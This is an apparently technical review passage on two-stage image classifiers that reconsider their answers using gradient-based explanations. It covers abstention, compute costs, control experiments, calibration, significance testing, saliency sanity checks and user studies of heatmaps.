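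### Answer, abstain or think again

Once a system has a first answer, it could return that answer, abstain and pass the picture to a person, or run the second stage. If the picture shows a house number and the labels are all animals and vehicles, the second stage can only replace one wrong label with another, so the system should abstain. If the picture is a blurred cat, one of the labels is correct and the second stage may find it. Nearly equal probabilities across the labels don't distinguish these cases, and GradNorm could give both pictures a low score.

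Whether a system should answer or abstain depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 10 and a human check a loss of 2. Answering with confidence $p$ has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$, so the system should answer only when $p$ is above 0.8. This rule works only if the confidence is well calibrated. Introspective Learning roughly halved calibration error on blurred and noisy pictures, and this improvement may be more useful for abstention than its gain of three or four points in accuracy.

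A second stage can be worth running even if it never changes a label, because it can separate pictures that are safe to label from those that need a person. Suppose that for a picture with a confidence of 0.70, answering costs 3 and abstaining costs 2. The second stage costs 0.1, and for pictures like this one it raises the confidence to 0.95 half of the time and lowers it to 0.45 otherwise. The system then answers in the first case, at a cost of 0.5, and abstains in the second, at a cost of 2. The average cost, including the second stage, is 1.35, compared with 2 for abstaining without it.

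Choosing which pictures to reconsider for accuracy requires estimating how likely the second stage is to correct the first answer, compared with how likely it is to change a right answer to a wrong one. A score that predicts mistakes in the first answer gives only part of this information, because the second stage can't correct all of them.

### Reconsidering only some pictures

An invented case with 1,000 images shows what a trigger could do.

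| Images reconsidered | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60 | 30 | +3 points |
| The 300 least confident | 50 | 10 | +4 points |
| The other 700 | 10 | 20 | −1 point |

Running the second stage only on the 300 images where the first stage is least confident gives a larger gain than running it on all 1,000, with 30% of the extra computation. The first stage is nearly always right on the other 700, so reconsidering them can fix few errors and risks spoiling many correct answers. Reconsidering 300 random images would fix about 18 errors and spoil about nine correct answers, a gain of 0.9 points. A perfect trigger, which would select every image the second stage would fix and none it would spoil, would gain six points.

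The experiments on the two main designs don't show whether real systems behave like this, because they report only the net change in accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, Introspective Learning with ResNet-18 gives nine fewer correct answers per 10,000 than its first stage alone. The second stage might have fixed 100 errors and spoiled 109 correct answers, or fixed none and spoiled nine. A trigger could raise accuracy over the first stage by up to one percentage point in the first case, but not at all in the second. Anyone with the outputs of both stages could check this without new training, by sorting the pictures by first-stage confidence and counting how many answers the second stage fixed and spoiled.

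A trigger based on confidence is also weakest on damaged pictures, where users need it most. Confidence can become less reliable as the damage increases, as it did with altered brightness and saturation, and the trigger will miss any wrong answer given with high confidence. If confidence does fall, more pictures cross the threshold and computation increases. A designer who sets the threshold on clean pictures should therefore not expect the gain or the 30% to hold on other pictures.

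### Counting passes

How much computation could be saved depends on how much the second look takes. The table lists the number of passes per picture after training. In the third column, "last layer" means the pass stops at that layer and takes almost no computation.

| System | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 1 | 0 |
| GradNorm or GradTrust | 1 | 1, last layer (avoidable) |
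| Introspective Learning | 1, plus a small network | 1, last layer (avoidable) |
| Gradient Short-Circuit | 1 | 1, partial (avoidable in the penultimate layer) |
| ODIN | 2 | 1 |
| Reflective-Net | 2 | 1, partial |
| Cao and colleagues' feedback network | about 56 to 256 | about 50 to 250 |

The last row assumes one forward and one backward pass for each of 10 to 50 rounds of search, for five classes, plus the first prediction and five crops.

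Measured computation can differ from these counts. Gu, Qiao and Li report that their method takes 2.1 times the computation of an ordinary prediction, or 4.0 times without the shortcut for the second forward pass. They report 3.2 times for ODIN and 1.05 times for the energy score. The 2.1 figure is surprisingly high for a method that needs only a table of weights, which suggests that their program runs an unnecessary backward pass.

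If Reflective-Net used a trigger to reconsider only 30% of the pictures, its average computation would fall from roughly two to three times that of an ordinary classifier to between 1.3 and 1.6 times. This assumes that the trigger itself adds almost no computation, which is true of confidence and the margin.

Skipping the second stage of Introspective Learning would save little computation, because that stage needs only about 223,000 multiplications, while even a small convolutional network typically needs tens of millions. The 2022 program extracted gradients one picture at a time, which Prabhushankar and AlRegib list as a limitation because it leaves much of the hardware idle. Computing the features directly from $h$ and the logits would remove that delay. A trigger would then be useful only for preventing the second stage from changing right answers.

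## Testing whether the explanation caused the gain

A second stage adds more training, weights, input and computation, any of which can raise accuracy even if the explanation is worthless. Measuring the explanation's contribution requires replacing it with something uninformative while keeping everything else the same. In one such test, on systems that answer questions about pictures, the explanations contributed almost nothing to the overall gain.

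### Looking at the wrong regions

In visual question answering (VQA), a network receives a picture and a question, such as "Is this food sweet?", and picks an answer. Networks often rely on the question's wording alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this by using different answer frequencies in the training and test sets. For yes/no questions, "no" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set.

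HINT (Selvaraju et al., 2019) and SCR (Wu and Mooney, 2019) try to break the habit by training networks to use the regions people consider relevant. Both measure a region's influence by the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to the region's features. HINT trains the network so that regions people rank as more relevant have more influence. SCR penalises the network if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the region that most influences the correct answer influences a wrong answer even more. Both methods raised test accuracy by eight to ten points.

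Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the relevant regions were responsible for the gain. After a network's ordinary training, they fine-tuned it with each visual grounding method using four kinds of importance scores: people's scores, those scores reversed, random scores, and random scores redrawn on every pass through the data. They averaged each result over five runs.

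HINT scored 48.2% with the relevant regions, 48.0% with the reversed scores and 48.1% with either kind of random score, compared with 40.1% for the original network. SCR gave the same picture overall, though the results differ by type of question:

| Training | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 40.1% | 41.1% | 12.0% | 47.2% |
| SCR, relevant regions | 49.1% | 70.3% | 11.5% | 48.0% |
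| SCR, irrelevant regions | 49.2% | 73.4% | 11.5% | 46.4% |
| SCR, random regions | 49.1% | 74.7% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| No regions, answers pushed to zero | 48.9% | 69.8% | 11.3% | 47.8% |

Nearly all of the gain is on yes/no questions, where a network can improve just by answering "no" less often. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the network forget the answer frequencies it learned in training. With SCR, training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 75.9% using relevant regions and to 70.0% using random ones. On VQAv2, a related collection whose answer frequencies don't change between training and testing, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

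The last row of the table tests this account with an added loss that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero for 1% of the training questions. This loss uses no information about regions, yet the gain was almost as large as with SCR.

The relevant regions had some effect. On the "other" questions, SCR scored 2.9 points higher with relevant regions than with random ones. But most of that gap came from random regions lowering accuracy, and the zeroing method, which used no regions, came within 0.2 points of SCR.

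### Two replies

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism and designed a method to address it. They train the network to match people's importance scores, answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when given only unimportant ones, and keep the unimportant ones from influencing its answer. They report gains of up to 4.7 points on computer-generated scenes with changed answer frequencies, and no such improvement with random scores.

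Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the usual tests of visual grounding methods are unfair. The networks typically receive a list of detected objects instead of the picture, and the detector often misses or mislabels the relevant object. In their main dataset, only 30% of training questions came with all the visual information needed. If a region shows a cow but the detector has recorded something else, training the network to rely on that region can't teach it about cows.

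They therefore added the missing information to the training inputs and tested on questions whose inputs were already complete. These are the accuracies on test questions with changed answer frequencies:

| Method | Usual training inputs | Corrected training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% |
| SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% |
| VisFIS | 57.6% | 68.8% |

Correcting the inputs adds 6.6 points without any guidance. Guidance then adds 6.3 points with VisFIS, but less than two with HINT or SCR. The quality of the guidance seems to matter, because VisFIS scored 66.4% when the researchers matched objects to the marked regions by position only, which labels many irrelevant objects as relevant. These results show that the right regions can help when the input contains the evidence, but they don't support the original claims for HINT and SCR on VQA-CPv2, where random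 regions worked just as well.

### Six controls for a two-stage classifier

The same reasoning applies to an image classifier that answers twice. Each of these controls rules out one rival explanation for a gain. The training and the test pictures should stay the same apart from the stated change.

1. Replace the explanations with random numbers, both in training and in use. This removes retraining as the cause. The numbers should have the same average and spread as real explanations, because badly scaled noise could harm the second stage and make the explanations look good by comparison. Reflective-Net beat noise by only about half a point on average.
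2. Give each picture the explanation of another picture. A swapped explanation has the structure of a real one, so this removes the possibility that any structured extra input would help. It is worth repeating the test with swaps only between pictures for which the first stage predicted the same class. If the gain survives, the second stage is probably using the explanation just to read off the predicted class.
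3. Train a second stage of equal size on the first stage's activations and logits. This removes extra weights as the cause. It also removes feature scaling, provided that one scales both kinds of input alike and tunes weight decay separately for each. Introspective Learning beat networks of similar size that used activations, but probably without matched scaling.
4. Apply temperature scaling to both stages before comparing their confidence. This removes the possibility that a much cheaper correction would have improved calibration as much.
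5. Spend the same amount of computation on an ensemble or on data augmentation. Reflective-Net takes two to three times the computation of an ordinary classifier, so a fair competitor is the average of two or three ordinary classifiers. Introspective Learning adds very little computation, and its natural competitor is the small network from the third control.
6. Make sure that no oracle supplies the explained class at test time. The simplest check is to delete the test labels, run the whole system, and restore the labels only to score the answers.

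Augmentation needs particular attention because both designs started from baselines trained with little or none. Schneider and Vlachos used no augmentation, and Prabhushankar and AlRegib trained their main first-stage networks with only random horizontal flips.

### Temperature scaling

Once a network classifies nearly all of its training pictures correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, link this to the overconfidence of large networks. They found that a one-number correction called temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

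$$p_c = \frac{e^{y^c/T}}{\sum_j e^{y^j/T}}$$

With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the predicted class has a probability of 0.84 at $T = 1$ and 0.63 at $T = 2$. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The temperature is chosen to give the highest likelihood on held-out pictures.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib report that calibration error on corrupted pictures was roughly half as large after the second stage as after the first, but they did not apply temperature scaling to the first stage. Temperature scaling fits a single number, and it might have achieved some or all of that improvement without gradient-based explanations.

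Temperature scaling might also have achieved little. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out and test pictures come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted on clean pictures may be too low for corrupted ones. The first stage's calibration error on clean pictures was only 0.04, so the fitted correction could be small. A fair comparison would fit a temperature for each stage on the same clean pictures and test both on the corrupted ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends temperature scaling as a baseline because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences between models.

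Weight decay is another possible cause. Guo and colleagues found that calibration improved as they increased weight decay, even beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. The second stage of Introspective Learning used ten times as much weight decay as the first, so some of its better calibration may come from weight decay rather than introspection. Comparing it with a network trained on activations with the same weight decay would show how much.

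### Counting fixed and spoiled answers

Suppose a first stage labels 90% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and a second stage raises this by 0.365 points. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ pictures is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{10{,}000}} = 0.003$$

or 0.3 points. This is roughly how far the measured accuracy strays by chance from the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. If one tested the two stages on separate sets of 10,000 pictures, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 0.42 points, which is more than the gain.

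But both stages label the same pictures, and those that both get right or both get wrong don't help to decide which stage is better. A paired test uses only the others. To run one, save both labels for every picture and count four groups, as in this invented case:

| | Second stage right | Second stage wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First stage right | 8,900 | 100 (spoiled) |
| First stage wrong | 137 (fixed) | 863 |

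The net gain is 37 pictures, or 0.37 points. If the second stage made no real difference to accuracy, each of the 237 changes would be as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one, and the standard error of the net gain would be the square root of 237, or about 15 pictures. The observed gain is 2.4 times that. Chance would produce a gain or loss at least this large about 2% of the time (McNemar's test).

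A net gain of 37 answers is weaker evidence when more answers changed. If 47 answers were fixed and 10 spoiled, the gain is almost five standard errors. If 337 were fixed and 300 spoiled, it is only about 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time.

To judge the explanation itself, one should make the same count between the second stage with real explanations and the second stage with noise. Shrestha and colleagues report enough to do this roughly for HINT. The version with relevant regions and the version with fixed random regions were both right or both wrong on 90.9% of questions. Given their accuracies, about 4.6% of questions came out right only with relevant regions and 4.5% only with random ones. The relevant regions therefore changed which questions the network got right, but hardly changed how many. (VQA scoring gives partial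 credit, so these figures are approximate.)

### Repeating the training

A paired test on one trained system shows whether that system improved. Another random start might give a different result, so one has to repeat the whole procedure several times, with a new first stage each time. Schneider and Vlachos trained seven networks for each setting, and the gain for ResNet on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.4 points. An average gain of 0.365 points over seven runs therefore has a standard error of 0.15 points and is 2.4 standard errors above zero, just short of the 2.45 that the usual t-test requires for significance. About a dozen runs would give an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size.

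More runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the test pictures, because every run uses the same ones. The corrupted collection CIFAR-10C contains 95 versions of the same 10,000 photographs, so it provides much less independent evidence than 950,000 different photographs would. Introspective Learning's gain of 3.5 points is still much larger than this uncertainty. Even if the 95 versions of each photograph counted as one picture, the standard error of the first stage's accuracy would be about 0.5 points.

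Choosing settings on the test pictures can also inflate a gain. Prabhushankar and AlRegib compared nine loss functions on CIFAR-10C and used the best one, which scored 71.4%. The other eight scored between 69.5% and 70.9%, still above the first stage's 67.9%, so selection didn't create the gain, though it may have exaggerated the size slightly.

### Replications and larger networks

The main results for both designs come from their inventors, so an independent replication would guard against mistakes that a research group repeats in all its own experiments. The closest thing to a replication of Reflective-Net is its inventors' second set of experiments, published in 2023, in which the largest early gain over noise almost disappeared. Schneider and Vlachos have published their code, so other researchers could build on these experiments. Prabhushankar and AlRegib discuss Reflective-Net as earlier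 work but don't test it against their own method.

The original experiments are also small by current standards. Reflective-Net's largest images are TinyImageNet's 64 by 64 pixel photographs, and Schneider and Vlachos leave transformers to future work. Introspective Learning's Office and VisDA tests used larger photographs but few classes, and the paper doesn't measure the second stage's accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All of its classifiers are convolutional networks. GradTrust's ImageNet tests included transformers, but GradTrust doesn't produce a second answer.

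The table shows the two main designs' results on the six controls and the number of changed answers. It includes HINT and SCR for comparison, although they use explanations only in training.

| Control | Reflective-Net | Introspective Learning | HINT and SCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise explanations | Beat noise on all four pairings, each time by less than a point and once by only 0.1 | Not faced, but retraining the last layer gave no gain | Failed |
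| Another picture's explanation | Not faced | Not faced | Not faced, but failed with irrelevant regions of the same picture |
| Equal-sized second stage on activations | Not faced | Passed, with doubts about scaling and weight decay | Not applicable |
| Temperature scaling | Not applicable, since it claims only accuracy | Not faced | Not applicable, since the claims concern accuracy |
| Ensemble or augmentation with equal computation | Not faced | Not faced at equal computation; an ensemble did better on rotated pictures | Not faced, but a simpler training penalty did about as well |
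| No oracle at test time | Passed in its ordinary results | Passed | Passed |
| Fixed and spoiled answers | Not reported | Not reported | Estimable from published overlaps |

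## Judging whether the model has become easier to understand

A two-stage classifier can be easier to understand than an ordinary one in three different senses, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful to the first-stage classifier | Changing the network or the picture changes the explanation in step with the answer |
| The system can explain its final answer | An explanation of the second stage that passes the same tests |
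| People predict or correct the system better | An experiment in which people who see explanations do better than people who don't |

Showing that a heatmap is faithful to the network doesn't show that it is useful to people. People can also find a heatmap persuasive when it is wrong about the network.

### Randomizing the network

Some heatmaps look convincing because they trace the outline of the object, which an edge detector can do without any classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. One replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back, and recomputes the heatmap after each step. The other trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels and compares its heatmaps with the original network's. If the heatmaps hardly change, they can't be showing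 what the network learned.

To compare two heatmaps, the researchers used three scores listed in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Rank correlation measures whether both maps rank positions in the same order of importance. Another score compares the maps' visual structure, and the third compares the directions of their edges.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes both as essentially edge detectors. It also reports that multiplying each pixel by its gradient leaves the outline of a bird visible no matter how many layers are randomized. Learning by Self-Explaining trains its critic on this product of pixel and gradient.

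The remaining methods were harder to judge because some scores showed a change between maps that looked very similar, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map whether the network had trained on real labels or random ones.

A faithful explanation method must pass the weight-randomization test, but an unfaithful one can pass too. Suppose a program computes Grad-CAM correctly and then mirrors every heatmap from left to right. The mirrored maps mark the wrong places, but randomizing the weights changes them exactly as much as it changes the correct maps, so the program still passes.

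Passing the test shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights, but researchers still sometimes read more into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, a transformer for classifying pictures, and finds little similarity between the maps before and after randomization. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

Reflective-Net's inventors mention Grad-CAM's pass when they discuss their choice of method, but they report no randomization test of their own many-channel version.

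### What a heatmap leaves out

Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions, it can miss a feature whose effect depends on where it appears. Suppose a feature raises the score for "truck" in the left half of the picture and lowers it by the same amount in the right half. The gradients are then 1 on one side and −1 on the other, so they average to zero and the feature disappears from the heatmap, even if it determines the answer. Reflective-Net's explanations use the same averages, so they omit it too.

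This can't happen at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, where the gradient is the same at every position. It can happen at earlier layers, and in networks such as the original VGG that have several layers after the last feature maps.

Even a correct map shows only where the evidence is. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* gives the example of a red sports car that a classifier labels "positive". A map that highlights the car doesn't show whether the classifier responded to a car, the colour red or sportiness, so nobody can use it to predict how the classifier would label a red bus. Learning by Self-Explaining failed on coloured digits because of the same ambiguity.

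A heatmap can also stay much the same when the answer changes. In *VOICE*, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) show a photograph of a dog and a cat that a VGG-16 correctly labels "bullmastiff". After they alter the pixels to fool the network, the label becomes "boxer". Grad-CAM highlights the dog's features both times, so a person would see much the same justification for a right answer and a wrong one. This is one selected picture, but it is enough to show that a plausible heatmap doesn't guarantee a correct label.

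Deletion tests, like those run on Learning by Self-Explaining, come closer to measuring faithfulness than randomization tests do, because they check whether removing the marked parts changes the answer. But if the test keeps the marked region and blanks out the rest, a map that marks the whole picture gets a perfect score. Prabhushankar and AlRegib make this objection to all tests that rely on masking, and recommend reporting a map's uncertainty alongside its score.

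### The final answer has no explanation

Suppose Reflective-Net's first stage answers "cat" and its second stage changes the answer to "dog". The system has computed an explanation only for "cat", the answer it rejected. Even if the second stage keeps "cat", the explanation still describes the first stage, and the second could have reached the same label for other reasons.

The second stage is an ordinary network, so one could compute gradients for it too. But its score $y$ depends on the picture $x$ in two ways, directly and through the explanation $R$, which the first stage computed from the same picture:

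$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial y}{\partial R}\,\frac{dR}{dx}$$

A pixel map that treats the explanation as fixed contains only the first term. Adding the second term requires tracing the explanation back through the first stage. If a change to the picture makes the first stage predict a different class, the system switches to an explanation of that class, and even the full gradient doesn't capture this jump.

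The second stage of Introspective Learning takes 640 gradient values as input instead of the image. A list of the most influential values would mean little to someone who doesn't already know what the activations represent.

A network may also benefit from explanations that don't suit people. People are used to single heatmaps, but Reflective-Net's second stage usually gained more from explanations with many channels, which a person would find hard to read. "Fast and Slow Thinking in Neural Networks" shows three of 16 channels from an early layer, and in one of them nearly the whole car is bright. The paper attributes such differences from Grad-CAM mostly to the way it displays the images, because stretching each one to the full range of brightness can make faint values look strong. It also questions whether methods designed to explain models to people suit a network's own use, and proposes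 "explainability for self-reflection" as a separate field.

### Reconstructing pictures from the second stage

*Fast and Slow Thinking in Neural Networks* examines the second stage of Reflective-Net directly, using ClaDec, an earlier method by the same researchers. ClaDec trains a decoder to rebuild the input picture from a layer's activations. The parts it can rebuild show what information the layer still holds.

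"Fast and Slow Thinking in Neural Networks" computes reconstructions from the penultimate activations of a second stage trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. It runs the second stage twice on each picture, once with an explanation of the correct class and once with an explanation of a random class, and compares the reconstructions.

- A sandal with an explanation for "boot" came out as a mixture of a sandal and a boot.
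- An unusual bag, shaped a little like a T-shirt, came out closer to a typical bag than the original picture was when the explanation was correct. With an explanation for "sweatshirt", the result was very blurred and had faint traces of a sweatshirt.
- A sneaker looked similar in both reconstructions, although the random explanation was for "boot".

In many cases, they report, the explanation made little difference.

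The sandal example is good evidence that an explanation can change what the second stage represents, not just its final decision. This gives some support to the paper's interpretation that the explanation makes up for features that responded weakly. But the hint account, in which the second stage simply reads a class from the explanation, predicts much the same pictures. Activations that contain evidence for both "sandal" and "boot" would probably produce a mixture in either case.

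The reconstructed bag is weaker evidence, because a decoder trained on many typical bags will tend to produce one whenever the activations point to that class. The improvement may therefore come from the decoder. The inventors chose the examples and don't report how often each outcome occurred. They also compared correct explanations with random ones, but in use the system explains the class it predicts. A reconstruction also can't fully explain why the second stage gave its answer, because a layer can hold information that the next layer ignores.

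### Why a spoonbill rather than a flamingo

The heatmaps from Introspective Learning look more like answers to a person's questions than plain Grad-CAM heatmaps do. In the spoonbill example, plain Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body and beak. The contrastive map highlights the neck when the question is why the bird isn't a flamingo, and the body when the question is why it isn't a crane. For a Bugatti convertible, the map highlights the open top in contrast to a Bugatti coupe and the whole car in contrast to a Volvo. In a seismic image, the map follows a fault line that plain Grad-CAM marks only as a broad area.

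The chain rule shows what these maps contain. Write $H^j$ for the plain Grad-CAM map of class $j$ before ReLU, and $p_j$ for that class's probability. If the loss is cross-entropy with the contrast class $Q$ as the supposed label, the contrastive map before ReLU is

$$G^Q = \sum_j p_j H^j - H^Q$$

When the network is confident of its prediction $P$, this is close to $H^P - H^Q$. Subtracting the flamingo map from the spoonbill map leaves the places that count more for "spoonbill" than for "flamingo".

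Suppose the body has a value of 6 in both plain maps, while the neck has 3 for "spoonbill" and −1 for "flamingo". The contrastive values are 0 for the body and 4 for the neck, so the neck stands out even though the body is stronger evidence for "spoonbill". This is useful, and a plain heatmap doesn't show it. But the neck would also get 4 if its plain values were 5 and 1, even though it would then be evidence for "flamingo" rather than against it. The map can't distinguish the two cases, and nothing in it refers to the S-shape in Prabhushankar and AlRegib's written explanation.

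The maps also do not explain the second answer. The network behind the spoonbill picture is a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and the paper reports no second stage for it. The paper also shows no heatmaps for the second stages it does report.

The examples are also few and selected, and the 2022 paper involved no experiments with people. Its closest link to human judgement is a test of image quality. Adding introspection to an existing program brought the program's scores closer to people's ratings, but this doesn't show that people understand the program.

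### Measuring the uncertainty of an explanation

VOICE, which stands for "variance of induced contrastive explanations", combines many contrastive maps into one:

1. The network predicts a class.
2. For every class with a probability above a small threshold (0.00001 in the published pictures), the system computes a contrastive map.
3. It stacks the maps and takes the variance at each pixel. High values make up the uncertainty map.

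The reasoning starts from a standard formula that splits a variance into two parts. With $y$ for the network's output and $S$ for the part of the picture that the explanation keeps,

$$V[y] = V\bigl[E(y \mid S)\bigr] + E\bigl[V(y \mid S)\bigr]$$

Prabhushankar and AlRegib argue that masking tests address only the first term of the formula, and that VOICE captures the second, which comes from features the explanation left out. The formula only loosely justifies VOICE, because it concerns variation in the network's output, while VOICE measures variation among heatmaps.

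In the formula for contrastive maps, the sum $\sum_j p_j H^j$ is the same for every contrast class, so it drops out of the variance. Apart from the effect of ReLU, VOICE applied to Grad-CAM therefore marks the places where the candidate classes' plain heatmaps differ most. These places could be a source of doubt, but they could equally contain evidence that clearly rules out half the candidates.

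The researchers tested VOICE on 500 ImageNet pictures with six networks and four gradient-based methods. They measured the overlap between the uncertainty map and the explanation by dividing the area that both mark by the area that at least one marks. On all five convolutional networks, the average overlap was larger when the prediction was wrong. For VGG-16 with Grad-CAM, it was 0.39 for correct predictions and 0.52 for wrong ones. So when a network is wrong, the features that supposedly justify its answer tend to be the ones that VOICE marks as uncertain.

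The exception was a Swin Transformer, where two of the four methods showed the opposite. Prabhushankar and AlRegib attribute this to false overlap created by enlarging a 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels. The expected pattern returned for Grad-CAM++, one of the two methods, when they used a stricter threshold for what counts as marked. A second measure, the average of the uncertainty map divided by its spread, was higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones with every network and method.

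These are differences between averages, so they don't show how often the overlap would identify a particular mistake. The study also doesn't compare the overlap with plain confidence, which needs no backward pass. A large overlap isn't always a sign of error, because an unfamiliar picture that VGG-16 labelled correctly also had one. Prabhushankar and AlRegib note that VOICE works only with gradient-based methods.

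### What people learn from heatmaps

*CX-ToM* reports an experiment on whether explanations help people predict an image classifier's output. The participants were psychology students with no background in the field, in groups of 12, and people who had trained image classifiers, in groups of five. Each person first studied 25 pictures along with the labels assigned by a VGG-16 network. One group saw no explanations, and each of the others saw one kind. Then everyone predicted how the network would label eight new pictures, which were shown without labels or explanations.

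| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| CAM, Grad-CAM's predecessor | 24.0% | 37.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| TCAV, which measures the importance of concepts such as stripes | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines selected for the user | 72.1% | 74.5% |

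A fault-line is a small set of concepts whose removal or addition would change the network's answer. For a picture of a deerhound, removing "woolliness" and adding a black-and-white pattern would change the answer to "greyhound".

*CX-ToM* reports that none of the three kinds of heatmap differed significantly from no explanation, but the published figures make this hard to check. With eight pictures, each person's score can change only in steps of 12.5 points. The spread of 3.1 points printed for Grad-CAM is therefore too small to be the variation between people. If it is a standard error, Grad-CAM's gain of 7.8 points among non-experts is about 1.9 standard errors and could be chance. By the same calculation, SmoothGrad's gain of 16.2 points is about four standard errors, which would be significant.

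The large advantage of fault-lines should be treated with some caution, because the researchers invented the method and removed unclear concepts and fault-lines by hand. The weak result for Grad-CAM is easier to believe. In a follow-up with repeated sessions, people who saw Grad-CAM maps didn't improve significantly. Participants also said they trusted the network less after seeing heatmaps than after seeing no explanation.

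Explanations can also persuade people of something false. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) altered Grad-CAM explanations of a text classifier and found that the altered versions fooled people in an experiment with 200 participants. They also found that a program with basic knowledge of the classifier can detect inconsistencies in such explanations without knowing the subject matter. The study used text, so it doesn't show how persuasive a false heatmap on a picture would be.

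This matters for Reflective-Net because two of its developers took part in that study, and they deliberately use explanations of wrong classes to train it. The developers acknowledge that someone could see this as an attempt to deceive. During training, only the second stage receives these explanations, but an interface that showed people a well-drawn map for a wrong class could mislead them even if nobody had altered the map.

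No published study has tested whether Reflective-Net or Introspective Learning makes a model easier for people to understand. User tests of related explanations are also rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) counts only a handful of papers that tested counterfactual explanations of pictures on people. A suitable experiment would show people the model's first answer, its explanation and the final answer, then ask them to predict the final answer for new pictures. One comparison group should see no explanations, and another should see explanations of other pictures.

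### When the second look repeats the first one's bias

Prabhushankar and AlRegib expect the second stage of Introspective Learning to strengthen the first stage's biases, as confirmation bias does in people. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them. The second stage would train on the same pictures, in which water is a reliable cue, and nothing in its training would discourage it from relying on the water.

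The paper doesn't measure this effect, and a bias could also stay the same or shrink. One could check by comparing the accuracy of the two stages on photos of waterbirds on land. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because it can rise while accuracy on some classes falls, as happened on VisDA.

A biased second stage can also make a system look more trustworthy than it is. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80% of pictures with ten possible labels. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong labels, an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. If the second classifier always repeats the first, they agree on every picture but are right on only 80%. A person who sees the same label twice, with a heatmap attached, cannot tell which case applies.

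For sensitive uses, Prabhushankar and AlRegib recommend that a person intervene between the two stages, for example by giving the network a counterfactual to reflect on. The person could ask what the network would answer if the bird stood on grass. That would add information that the first stage lacks, but it requires someone who already suspects that the background is influencing the answer.

### Building the slow stream from concepts

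In *An inherently interpretable deep learning model for local explanations using visual concepts*, Ullah, Zia and colleagues (2024) also start from fast and slow thinking, but they design their classifier, CA-SoftNet, to be interpretable from the beginning. A fast stream and a slow stream process the picture side by side, and a last layer combines their outputs. There is no first answer to explain with gradients or to override, so the design resembles the parallel version of dual-process theory more than the default-interventionist one.

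The fast stream is a small network with four convolutional layers. The slow stream compares parts of the picture with a stored collection of visual concepts, such as a beak or a patch of colour. To build the collection, the researchers remove the backgrounds from training pictures, cut the objects into segments and group similar segments. A person then discards irrelevant concepts, and a second round of grouping merges those that several classes share. One merged group contains the red-orange plumage of the painted bunting and the vermilion flycatcher.

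For a new picture, the slow stream scores each segment's similarity to the stored concepts and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. With scores of 2 for "red-orange plumage" and 0 for "black beak", the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The stream outputs the weighted sum of the concepts' number lists and uses the concepts with the largest weights as the explanation.

| Collection | Slow stream alone | Both streams |
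|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 species | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Cars, 196 models | 82.2% | 83.7% |
| Skin lesions, 2016 | 86.2% | 93.6% |
| Skin lesions, 2017 | 85.9% | 90.3% |

On birds and cars, nearly all of the performance comes from the slow stream, so the concepts could account for most of the answer. On the skin images, where explanations matter most, the fast stream adds 7.4 and 4.4 points, and nothing explains its contribution. A doctor who saw only the concepts would have an incomplete explanation of the diagnosis. The slow stream itself is only partly transparent, because it measures similarity with features from two large pretrained networks.

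CA-SoftNet beats the researchers' own uninterpretable baseline, a network with eight convolutional layers, by 3.4 points on birds. Stronger uninterpretable models in their comparison reach up to 91.6%, six points above CA-SoftNet. Ullah and colleagues add that choosing concepts takes expertise, particularly in medicine, and that training may take longer than for simpler models.

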